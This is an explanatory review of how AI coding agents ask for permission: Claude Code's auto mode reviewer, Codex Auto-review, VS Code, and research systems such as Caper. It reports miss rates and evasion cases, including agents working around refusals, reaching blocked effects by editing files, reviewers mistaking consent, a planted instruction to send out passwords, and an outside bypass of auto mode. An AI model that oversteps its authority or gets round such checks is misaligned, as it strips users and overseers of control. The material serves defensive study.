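Janus is a platform for comparing ways to involve users in permission decisions. Brigham and colleagues built six permission assistants on it and tested them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, but its rules didn't always fit later cases. They also found that user input strengthened privacy and security, that help from a model could reduce the mental effort of deciding, and that no design did best in every setting.

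Simulated users let researchers try many designs easily and repeat the same situation exactly. They are weak evidence about human attention, because they show only the fatigue or carelessness that someone programs into them. Brigham and colleagues recognise that designers have to account for approval fatigue, but it would take a study with real people to find out how often they notice that a saved rule no longer fits.

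Software can also derive the scope from the task, without waiting for an approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes PAuth, which works out permissions from the user's plain-language request. This could help with the reunion if the user had named the guests. But the wording may be ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt can lead to wider permissions than the user intended.

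### Correcting a wrong guess

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions, then tried out five commercial products from Anthropic and OpenAI. Twelve of the proposals try to save users effort, eleven express permissions in a formal language, and twelve enforce them without leaving the decision to a model. None fully achieves all three aims.

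They also compare how much control users keep after the first decision. The table gives their assessment of AC4A and the preference predictor, and applies the same criteria to ConLeash:

| | Saves effort | Formal rules | Decides without a model | User can withdraw a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC4A | Yes | Partly | Not guaranteed, since applications supply the code | Yes |
| Preference predictor | Yes | No | No | Not clearly |
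| ConLeash | Partly, since the user picks each scope | Yes | Only after a model has assigned the labels | Not in the published loop |

The commercial products do worse on the three aims. Michael and Roesner found that they mostly offer a choice between frequent prompts and a model that decides with little explanation. In May and June 2026, the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting sometimes let the agent create an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. ChatGPT's chat mode, by contrast, required approval for every such action, and users could not give it in advance.

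The products are better than the proposals at letting users change or revoke a permission, though not consistently. Michael and Roesner found no way in Claude Cowork to withdraw a folder permission from a session that already had it. Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two others update their rules from the user's answers, with no way to undo the update. Michael and Roesner object to the assumption in such systems that "a one-time decision extrapolates to all future circumstances".

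That assumption is hardest to defend when software derived the rule from a single approval, because there may be no sign that the scope was wrong until an unsuitable case comes up. ConLeash partly allows for this, since a user who finds a grant too wide can add an invariant to block what they didn't mean to allow. But its rules can't express a time limit such as "allow for today", so a grant that suited one afternoon's work doesn't expire automatically when the work is done.

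## Can a model approve commands in the user's place?

ConLeash uses a model to describe each call but leaves the decision to rules the user has chosen. Claude Code's auto mode lets a second model decide. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) describes the launch in March, when auto mode was available only on Team plans and required an administrator's approval. Auto mode became the default in August, and on October 22 Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow within a week.

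Scripted runs, which have no user present, still start in Manual mode unless someone sets another mode. So do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data.

### From request to verdict

In auto mode, Claude Code handles each action that the agent requests in this order:

1. It applies the user's deny and ask rules and the narrower allow rules. A command that matches an allow rule for `npm test` runs without review.
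2. It lets through actions that only read and edits to files in the working folder, apart from the protected paths.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the automatic reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.
4. The reviewer makes a fast first check. It answers only "block" or "allow", without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
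5. If the first answer is "block", the reviewer goes over the same material again, now with instructions to reason carefully. The second answer decides.

Steps 4 and 5 follow the design Anthropic published in March. Most actions pass the first check, so the slow reasoning happens only where it might change the answer. The second check also takes less compute than one might expect, because its input differs from the first check's only in the final instruction and the system can reuse most of the work.

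A separate program scans what the agent reads, such as web pages and command output. If some text looks like a prompt injection, the program adds a warning to the conversation before the agent reads the text.

Agents can also hand work to helper agents, which makes authorisation harder to judge. The main agent's instruction looks to a helper like a message from the user, so anything in it seems authorised. The reviewer therefore checks the task before the helper starts, each action the helper takes, and finally the helper's work and report.

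### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except simple lookups) and the standing instructions in CLAUDE.md. Claude Code leaves out the agent's explanations and the results of its commands.

Because the reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations, the agent can't talk it into a bad decision by claiming, for example, that the user implicitly approved a deletion earlier. Hiding the results also keeps text planted in a file or web page from reaching the reviewer directly. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to some address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The reviewer never sees the file, but it can block the command because it sends passwords to an address the user never mentioned.

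Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs for the reviewer. The reviewer did worse on a set of overreaching actions when it also received the agent's messages and the command results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

When the reviewer model doesn't see the results of tool calls, it lacks information it needs to judge some commands. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. The reviewer can judge a script the agent wrote during the session, because the text is in the tool call. But it can't see inside a script that was already in the project, and many build and test commands run such scripts.

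### What counts as permission

The reviewer works from rules written in ordinary English. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* sorts them into levels:

- A hard deny rule always blocks. The built-in one covers sending private data outside, and the user has to leave auto mode to do it.
- A soft deny rule blocks actions such as force pushes and production releases unless something at the next two levels clears them.
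- An allow rule makes an exception to a soft deny rule, for example for releases to a test environment that resets every night.
- An explicit request from the user clears the remaining soft blocks if it describes the exact action.

The reviewer considers these allow rules when it judges a command, whereas a command that matches a text-based allow rule skips the reviewer.

By default, the reviewer trusts only the working folder and the servers its Git repository was already connected to when the session started. A company that keeps files in its own cloud storage will see refusals until someone describes that storage in the settings. Claude Code ignores such descriptions in a project's own settings files, because otherwise the author of a downloaded project could mark their own server as trusted.

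Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push until I review", the reviewer blocks pushes it would normally allow, and only the user can lift the limit. But Claude Code may drop that message, and the limit with it, when it shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends an ask or deny rule for any limit that has to last.

### Why broad allow rules don't apply

A command that matches an allow rule never reaches the reviewer, so auto mode suspends broad rules such as `python *`, rules for package managers' "run" commands, and rules that let the agent start helpers freely. Anthropic concedes that any list of such rules will be incomplete.

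Narrow allow rules stay in force, which leaves a smaller gap because a command with a destructive option skips the reviewer if a prefix rule covers it. The `classifyAllShell` setting closes the gap by suspending every allow rule for shell commands. Every shell command then has to wait for the reviewer, including the test runs that the rules were meant to speed up.

### After a refusal

In Manual mode, a refusal without a comment stops the agent, but in auto mode the agent carries on. It receives the refusal as the result of its command, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. A user who disagrees with a refusal can open `/permissions` and let Claude try the action again.

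When the model wrongly blocks a command, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, so the false alarm does little harm. A prompt that appears after a run of refusals may deserve more attention than usual, because the refusals are some evidence that something is wrong.

The risk is that the agent may reach the same harmful result another way. If the reviewer missed 17% of harmful actions and each attempt were independent, an agent that tried three harmful variants would get at least one through 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and most second attempts are probably safer than the first, but the example shows why the limit is low. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping.

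In scripted runs there is usually nobody to ask. The version Anthropic described in March ended the run when it reached the limit, but the current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue. Claude Code also refuses the action if the reviewer gives no verdict, for example because of a technical fault.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions before the launch:

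| Test set | Error measured | After the first check | After both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through two to three times as many harmful actions. The trade may still be better for safety, because users would probably switch to the mode with no checks if the reviewer wrongly blocked one call in 12.

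If a false-alarm rate of 0.4% applied to every call, a session of 29 calls, the average in the sessions that Li and colleagues collected, would have about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, reports that the payroll company Gusto found a refusal in roughly 10% of its sessions and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is working as intended. That may be true, but false alarms alone could produce a similar figure.

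The 17% comes from 52 actions, about nine of which got through, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set is small because it includes only dangerous actions that Claude attempted in real sessions and that someone noticed. These are also the cases that matter most, since the agent was trying to help and went too far.

### Taking consent for one thing as consent for another

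In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the dangerous action, such as a force push or a deletion, but wrongly treated something in the conversation as permission. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (the pull request), and the reviewer accepted this as consent to a force push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer applied that approval to the new action.

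Software that builds a lasting rule from one answer runs the same risk of generalising too far, but the reviewer generalises on the spot without saving a rule, and the user never sees it happen. Anthropic tried to correct the error by changing the reviewer's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The current rules address it more directly, because the user has to name the branch to approve a force push and an approval normally covers a single action. That should prevent the "clean up the PR" mistake if the reviewer follows the rule. But Anthropic hasn't repeated the test on the 52 actions in its later announcements, so it's unclear how much the rule helps.

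### The evidence from August 2026

Anthropic published new evidence when it made auto mode the default. Besides the experiment in which the reviewer caught 89% of dangerous commands, it reported an outside attack test, an analysis of real sessions and a test of prompt injection.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

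The unseen attacks are the strongest evidence here, because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the reviewer to them. The 7% figure makes the reviewer look a little better than it is, since it also counts attacks that Anthropic had studied. But Apollo designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weak points, so Anthropic says the figure shouldn't be taken as the miss rate in ordinary use.

Anthropic analyzed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval.

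The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how often the safety systems flag sessions in each mode. As a hypothetical example, suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode. The systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, 63 of them with serious harm, and 3,000 auto mode sessions, 72 of them with serious harm. The rates are 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, even though auto mode had more sessions with serious harm. Auto mode sessions may be flagged more often because they tend to run longer and contain more actions that could trigger a flag.

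Users also choose the mode to suit the work. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks every call by hand when he works on production systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions contain more chances to damage something important. Auto mode may still be safer, but the comparison doesn't show that it made those sessions safer.

Trajectory Labs ran the prompt injection test for Anthropic, with 72 scenarios tried ten times each:

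| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude models in auto mode | 0% |
| Claude models with no checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack without a reviewer, so the test measured the models' own resistance much more than the effect of auto mode. In Codex, the reviewer cut successful attacks by more than two thirds. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools in both products instead of the makers' versions, which have their own safeguards. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

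### Codex and VS Code

Codex offers a similar reviewer, *Auto-review*, but uses it only for actions that would otherwise bring up a prompt, such as a command that needs the network. Commands that stay within the sandbox's limits run without review.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone.

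In a separate test, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks requests users would approve, but not that its approvals are right, because users approve nearly everything. The safety tests used mostly invented cases. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for prompt injections was 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues say the additional misses were mostly actions that weren't serious enough to block.

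Codex's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's, including the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands, though not its hidden reasoning. It can also occasionally look something up. It could therefore check whether "job abc123" belonged to the user. But text planted in a command's output can reach it too. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, though Trębacz and colleagues don't say whether the testers used command output.

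The reviewer grades each request by risk. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk requests where policy allows, requires enough authorisation from the user for high-risk ones, and refuses critical ones. OpenAI's instruction to refused agents is much the same as Anthropic's, including a ban on reaching the same result by a workaround. Codex stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

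VS Code's *Assisted permissions* also uses a model to judge each tool call, but a call that the model doesn't approve goes to the user instead of back to the agent. Users have to select this level themselves, and they see a warning the first time they do. Microsoft says the judge can make mistakes and doesn't replace the user's judgement, but gives no error rates in its guide.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | VS Code Assisted permissions |
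|---|---|---|---|
| What the model judges | Most actions other than reading and project edits | Actions that would otherwise prompt, mainly to leave the sandbox | Each tool call |
| Does it see command results? | No | Yes | Microsoft's guide doesn't say |
| What follows a refusal | The agent tries another way, then the user decides | The agent tries another way or asks, then Codex stops the turn | The user decides |
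| Maker's miss rate for overreach | 17% of 52 real actions | 9.7% of invented cases | None in Microsoft's guide |

The two miss rates don't show that Codex's reviewer is better, because real and invented cases can differ greatly in difficulty. A clearer difference is that a mistaken approval in Codex removes the sandbox's protection for one action, while in Claude Code without the sandbox, every shell command the reviewer approves runs with the user's full access. The Claude Code reviewer therefore has many more chances to make a harmful mistake.

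VS Code hands doubtful cases to the user, who knows what they meant, but this brings back interruptions. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built much the same arrangement. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a colleague over Slack. He dropped the project when auto mode came out.

### Independent tests

Researchers outside the companies have found much higher miss rates on tests that were harder or of a different kind. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode soon after its launch on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests about running servers and software. Each request had a clear aim but left open which resources to touch or how far to go. Among the 253 actions that changed something, auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority.

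Part of the problem was that 36.8% of actions never reached the reviewer, because they were edits to project files. When a command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing the file where the tool keeps its records. Among the 160 actions it did review, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

The formula for the share of harmful commands that run, 1 − *a* × *c*, also applies here if *a* is the share that reaches the reviewer and *c* is the reviewer's catch rate. The two miss rates imply that about 64% of the harmful actions reached the reviewer, which caught 29.7% of those, so the formula gives 1 − 0.64 × 0.297, or 81%. Even a perfect reviewer would have missed the 36% that never reached it.

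Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the requests were so different. A reviewer that mistakes consent to one action for consent to another is especially likely to do badly when requests are ambiguous. How much this matters depends on how often developers write such requests. "Clean up the old branches" is not unusual, but most instructions don't involve deleting shared resources. The test also predates Apollo's work and the later rules.

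A second test shows what the reviewer loses by not seeing command results or files. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran auto mode on two sets of coding tasks:

| | Harm without approval | Harm in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| SABER, 682 tasks in which the obvious approach causes harm | 19.7% | 14.8% |
| YoloFS-Ext, 102 tasks in which a project's own tool hides a deletion or overwrite | 71.6% | 62.7% |

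In one task, the user asks the agent to update a database with `make migrate`, but the project's instructions for that command also delete three tables. The user requested the command and its text is harmless, so the reviewer has no reason to block it. When the researchers gave the same reviewing model a report of what each command had done in a trial run, harm on the second set fell to 6.9%.

This tests the design more than the product, because the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and the reviewer was a small OpenAI model instead of the Claude model that normally reviews commands. A better reviewer might notice more on SABER, but on the second set it would still have to guess what the hidden code did.

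In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured which calls a reviewer would allow if an agent attempted them. They took 97 office tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, and generated thousands of calls that the tasks didn't need, such as a payment to the wrong account. They tested five permission systems on these calls and weighted each wrongly allowed call by the harm it could do. A score of 0 means that the system allowed none of the unneeded calls, and 1 means that it allowed all of them.

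Auto mode scored 0.30, while the other four systems scored between 0.08 and 0.13. A simple list of permitted tools, with no limits on how the agent uses them, scored 0.36. But auto mode reduced the share of tasks completed by only 3.4 percentage points. AC4A, the system that computes the missing permission, reduced it by 35 points when the same model made the decisions. With that model, only Progent reduced it by less than auto mode did.

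Auto mode did catch some wrong details. When a task required raising a rent payment to 1,200, it allowed that change but blocked setting the payment to zero or one cent. Its score is probably high because it looks for dangerous actions, whereas Ajar counts every unneeded one, including many that do little harm. The tests also used office tools instead of shell commands and gave the reviewer no earlier actions to consider.

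While setting up the test, Sharma and colleagues noticed that auto mode allowed every call when the instruction to make it was in the user's message. A reviewer that defers to the user relies on the user having written that message. A developer who pastes a stranger's setup instructions into the prompt may give them the user's authority, much as in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

### Objections and replies

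One complaint about auto mode is that it's opaque. In most sessions the user sees only "Blocked by classifier" beside a refused command, because the model now scores severity instead of writing an explanation. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, the reason sent to the agent usually names the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". Users can print the built-in rules, ask for feedback on rules they write and see a list of recent refusals. This helps with refusals, but approved commands simply run, so the user gets no sign that an approval was a mistake. Codex returns a written rationale, and OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy with the source code.

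Another objection is that a general reviewer doesn't enforce what this particular user agreed to. Auto mode's score on Ajar supports this objection, as do the tests of ConLeash, in which auto mode stopped only 6 of 291 boundary crossings. Anthropic can reply that the reviewer reads the user's requests, limits and standing instructions, and that many crossings do no harm. Users can also add their own limits. An engineering manager at Garner Health, for example, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, because he doesn't want Claude to speak for him. Still, the reviewer interprets the user's wishes anew each time, whereas a deny rule applies whatever the reviewer decides.

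The third objection is that the company selling auto mode produced most of the evidence for it. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting outsiders run several tests and withhold their attacks from the company, but it still chose and paid for the tests. Independent tests produced worse results, but each used unusual requests, a substitute model or tasks outside coding. None compared the reviewer with people, so Anthropic's experiment remains the only direct comparison.

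The zero result in the prompt injection test needs particular caution. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that later in August an outside researcher got past auto mode in most of a small number of attempts.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems by hand. That advice fits the evidence only if the reviewers read more carefully than the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

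## What should the approver be shown?

Careful reading helps only if the prompt reveals the danger. Nothing in the text `make migrate` showed that the command would delete three tables, and without knowing what it would do, a person or a model had no good reason to refuse it.

A harness can describe a command in at least four ways:

| Form | What the approver reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
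| Raw command | `make migrate` | The effect depends on files the approver can't see |
| Plain description | "Run the database migration" | It gives the purpose, and the result may differ |
| Statement of consequences | "Deletes three tables from the project's database" | Someone has to work out the consequences first |
| Report of a trial run | "`app.db` shrank from 32 KB to 20 KB" | The harness has to run the command somewhere safe |

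Every design should keep the raw command available, because it is the only exact record of what the user is approving. Plain descriptions help people who can't read shell commands, such as Yan's participants from outside the software industry. Stating the consequences is more useful for spotting harm, because the approver can see whether the command spends money, sends something out, deletes something or reads private data.

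### What helps people refuse

Hossain and colleagues compare several of these forms. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

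The 80 volunteers were split evenly among four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
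| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For the invoices, the statement says that the attachment came from raw rows and that sending it would give the auditor a copy, but doesn't call this a violation. The user's instruction appears at the top of the prompt, so the participant can compare it with the statement.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The statement may have helped further. It did 7.9 percentage points better than the log after adjustment, but the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each prompt.

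Better prompts also took longer to read. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 28 more minutes with the fullest prompt than with the short description. The extra time is reasonable for a few risky commands but not for every test run.

A statement of consequences can also mislead. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, the software that would produce the statements flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported "unknown" for six. If it missed a violation, the user would see a reassuring prompt about a harmful action. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the study can't show whether people would notice a wrong one. Hossain and colleagues recommend linking each claim to the recorded events behind it and marking where evidence is missing.

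### Who writes the description?

An agent that has misunderstood its task will repeat the error when it describes its actions. If it mistakes a shared database for a test copy, it may write "Reset the test database", and a user who reads only that line has good reason to approve. After a prompt injection, the description may be deliberately false.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models as approvers on 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a card that separate software had built from the actual request.

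In one case, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss. The agent added a hidden copy to an address the user had never mentioned and left this out of its description. All 15 models approved the request when shown the description and refused it when shown the card.

The models refused 16% of harmless requests when judging from the card and none when judging from the description. Most of these refusals were a side effect of the test materials, which used placeholder text instead of real messages. Of the 103 refusals, 88 cited the placeholder text, and without those the rate would have been about 2%.

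The researchers wrote many of the harmful requests with misleading descriptions, so the 30% shows how badly an approver does when it has to rely on a false description, not how often agents' descriptions mislead in practice. No people took part, so the effect on human approvers could be larger or smaller.

A prompt could show the agent's explanation next to the facts. The explanation made little difference to the 15 models, none of which changed more than 2 of its 34 decisions when Kodathala and colleagues removed it from the card. People may be more easily persuaded. The researchers also simulated an approver who believes whatever the agent writes, and the card protected that approver only after they removed the explanation. That result follows largely from how they defined the approver, but an explanation could plausibly mislead a real person too.

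Claude Code hides the agent's explanations from its reviewer, but a human approver can still benefit from seeing the agent's reason for running a command. The explanation could appear below the facts, clearly labelled as the agent's.

Claude Code users can also press Ctrl+E at a supported prompt to see an explanation of the command and its risk without running it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). This could help someone who is already suspicious, but a user who finds the command routine has no reason to press the key.

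### Running the command before deciding

Wu and colleagues, in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a way to find out what a command does without relying on anyone's description. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a container, an isolated environment that holds a copy of the project and has no network access:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command there and records its file operations and attempts to connect to other computers. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
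3. It condenses the record into a short *effects report*.
4. A model reads the report and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changed container and gives the agent the output, so the command runs only once. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot.

The effects report lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted, and includes the changed lines for small text files. It also lists what the command printed, where it tried to connect and which files it had read beforehand. If the command read a password file, the report lists the file but leaves out the password. The report was typically 0.9 KB, or roughly 150 words, compared with 62.5 KB for the full record, which is far too long to be useful.

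The model also receives the user's task, the conversation so far and the command itself. Its instructions tell it to treat all of this as evidence and not to follow any instructions in it. They also warn that a report that lists no network activity or password reads doesn't prove the command is safe.

In one task, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script that came with the project and seemed to check its dependencies. The report showed that the script had read `.env`, where the project kept its passwords, and had tried to connect to outside servers. The model blocked the command and explained that this went beyond a dependency check.

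The agent receives this explanation as the result of its command, along with an instruction to find a safer way instead of trying the same operation in another form. The explanation includes the harmful effect or the limit that the command broke, but doesn't repeat any secrets. After Caper blocked `make migrate`, the agent backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which completed the task and kept the three tables.

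### Results compared with reading the text

The most informative test used the 102 tasks in which a project's own tool hides a deletion or an overwrite. Wu and colleagues gave each task a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They then gave the same model different amounts of information:

| What the model read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
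|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Both, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Both, plus the effects report | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without any approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When the model read the text, it prevented much of this harm, but mainly by blocking many commands, including most of the safe ones. Predictions prevented slightly more harm than the effects report but left the false alarms unchanged. The report mainly helped the model tell the dangerous tool from the harmless one.

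The report doesn't make up for a weak reviewer model. With a weaker model, it reduced blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The weaker model had probably been preventing harm by blocking commands too readily, and the report made it block fewer without making it much better at recognising damage.

On SABER, the set of 682 tasks in which the obvious approach causes harm, the differences were smaller. The harm rate was 19.7% without approval, between 14.8% and 18.8% with five systems that judge text, and 6.7% with Caper. Replacing Claude Code's built-in reviewer with Caper's check, while keeping the same reviewing model, reduced the harm rate from 14.8% to 10.0%. Wu and colleagues corrected errors in SABER's scoring, but Caper also had the lowest harm rate under the original scoring.

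The comparison with another system, YoloFS, suggests that it matters who reads the report. YoloFS shows the agent a summary of the changes after each command and lets the agent undo them. Even so, 35.3% of the 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm. Of the 36 runs where the agent undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. An agent seems to be a poor judge of whether a command it has just chosen went wrong. In normal use, YoloFS also holds the changes back until the user has reviewed them, but this test didn't include that review.

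Caper adds about half a second to each allowed command and a second and a half to each blocked one, on top of the roughly three seconds the model takes to decide. The bigger limitation is that a snapshot can only undo changes inside the container. If an agent asked a cloud provider to delete a database, as in the PocketOS case, Caper would record an attempted connection but not what the request would have done. Commands such as `npm install` need the network, so a harness would have to allow some sites during the trial.

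A program may also behave differently in a container or on a later run. Neither set of tasks includes an attacker who knows about the trial run and plans around it. The approvers were all models, so the study doesn't show whether people would refuse harmful commands more often if they saw an effects report. Hossain and colleagues' results make that seem likely, at least when people take the time to read the report.

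### Asking about a plan instead

A harness can also ask the user to approve a plan before the agent changes anything. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That is plausible, because plans are written in ordinary language.

The two percentages are hard to compare, though, because a task may have one plan and many commands. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, note that a single request to reorganise a project's login code can bring up dozens of prompts in Claude Code. If a user refuses each prompt with a probability of 3%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one refusal in a task with *n* prompts is

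1 − 0.97ⁿ.

The chance of at least one refusal is 39% over 16 prompts, the same as the rejection rate for plans, and 60% over 30 prompts. Real refusals aren't independent, but the calculation shows that users may push back about as often per task on commands as on plans.

Engineers can also reject a plan as an ordinary part of writing it. A guide from Anthropic tells them to ask what the plan could break, which step is riskiest and what other options Claude considered. It also tells them to keep revising the plan until someone who hasn't seen the conversation could carry it out. An engineer who follows this advice might reject several drafts without finding anything dangerous. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 39% includes requests for changes.

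People also use plans for harder work. *Plan Mode*, xAI's guide to its coding agent, recommends plans when requirements are unclear or the code needs major restructuring, and advises skipping them for obvious fixes. The agent's first proposal is more likely to be wrong on tasks where users ask for a plan.

So the gap doesn't show that people are better at catching danger in plans. To test that, researchers could repeat Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous step placed in a plan. Even an attentive user would miss some problems, because a plan can include a sensible step like "run the database migration" without showing what `make migrate` does.

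Plans are better for ruling out a whole approach. Salerno and colleagues point out that "don't read my password file" is different from "don't do anything that requires my password", and that current prompts don't let users distinguish the two. A plan can record the broader limit before the agent starts, and whoever approves the later commands can check them against it.

### One prompt, rewritten

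*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a real Codex prompt that is hard to read. The user had asked the agent to replace "hello" with "replaced" in a file called `../foo`, and Codex asked for approval to run a whole script written as one line. The script checks that the file exists, stops with an error message if it doesn't, replaces the word and prints the matching lines. Only this part changes anything:

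```bash
sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo
```

The user has to find `sed -i` in the middle of the line and know that `-i` makes `sed` overwrite the file. One of the answers offered was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i".

A clearer prompt might look like this:

```text
Change a file outside this project?

You asked:  replace hello with replaced in file ../foo
Effect:     changes one line, from "hello" to "replaced"
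Target:     /home/user/foo
Undo:       not automatic; the command keeps no copy of the old file
Network:    not used

[Run once]   [Refuse]   [Show full command]

[Always allow "sed -i"]
Would let later commands that begin with "sed -i" change any file
you can change, in all your projects and outside the sandbox,
until you remove the rule.
```

The harness can fill in each line without relying on the agent. It can copy the request from the conversation and get the effect from a trial run on a copy of the file. The operating system can supply the full path, which matters because `../foo` is easy to mistake for a file inside the project. For the "Undo" line, the harness can check whether Git or a backup has the current version. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing this because a deletion the user can easily undo is very different from a permanent change.

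Written out like this, the lasting grant looks far too broad for a one-word edit. A prefix rule can't limit it to this file, because the filename comes at the end of the `sed` command. A good harness would leave out the last option, or offer one that covers only edits to `/home/user/foo`. Current versions of Codex probably wouldn't offer the original grant either, because a rule for `sed -i` wouldn't approve the longer script that triggered the prompt.

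Sometimes the harness can't determine a command's effect, for example because `python3 setup.py` needs the network and can't finish a trial run. The prompt should then read "Effect: unknown; this runs a program that could change any file you can change". This is less informative than a full report but more accurate than a description such as "Set up the project".
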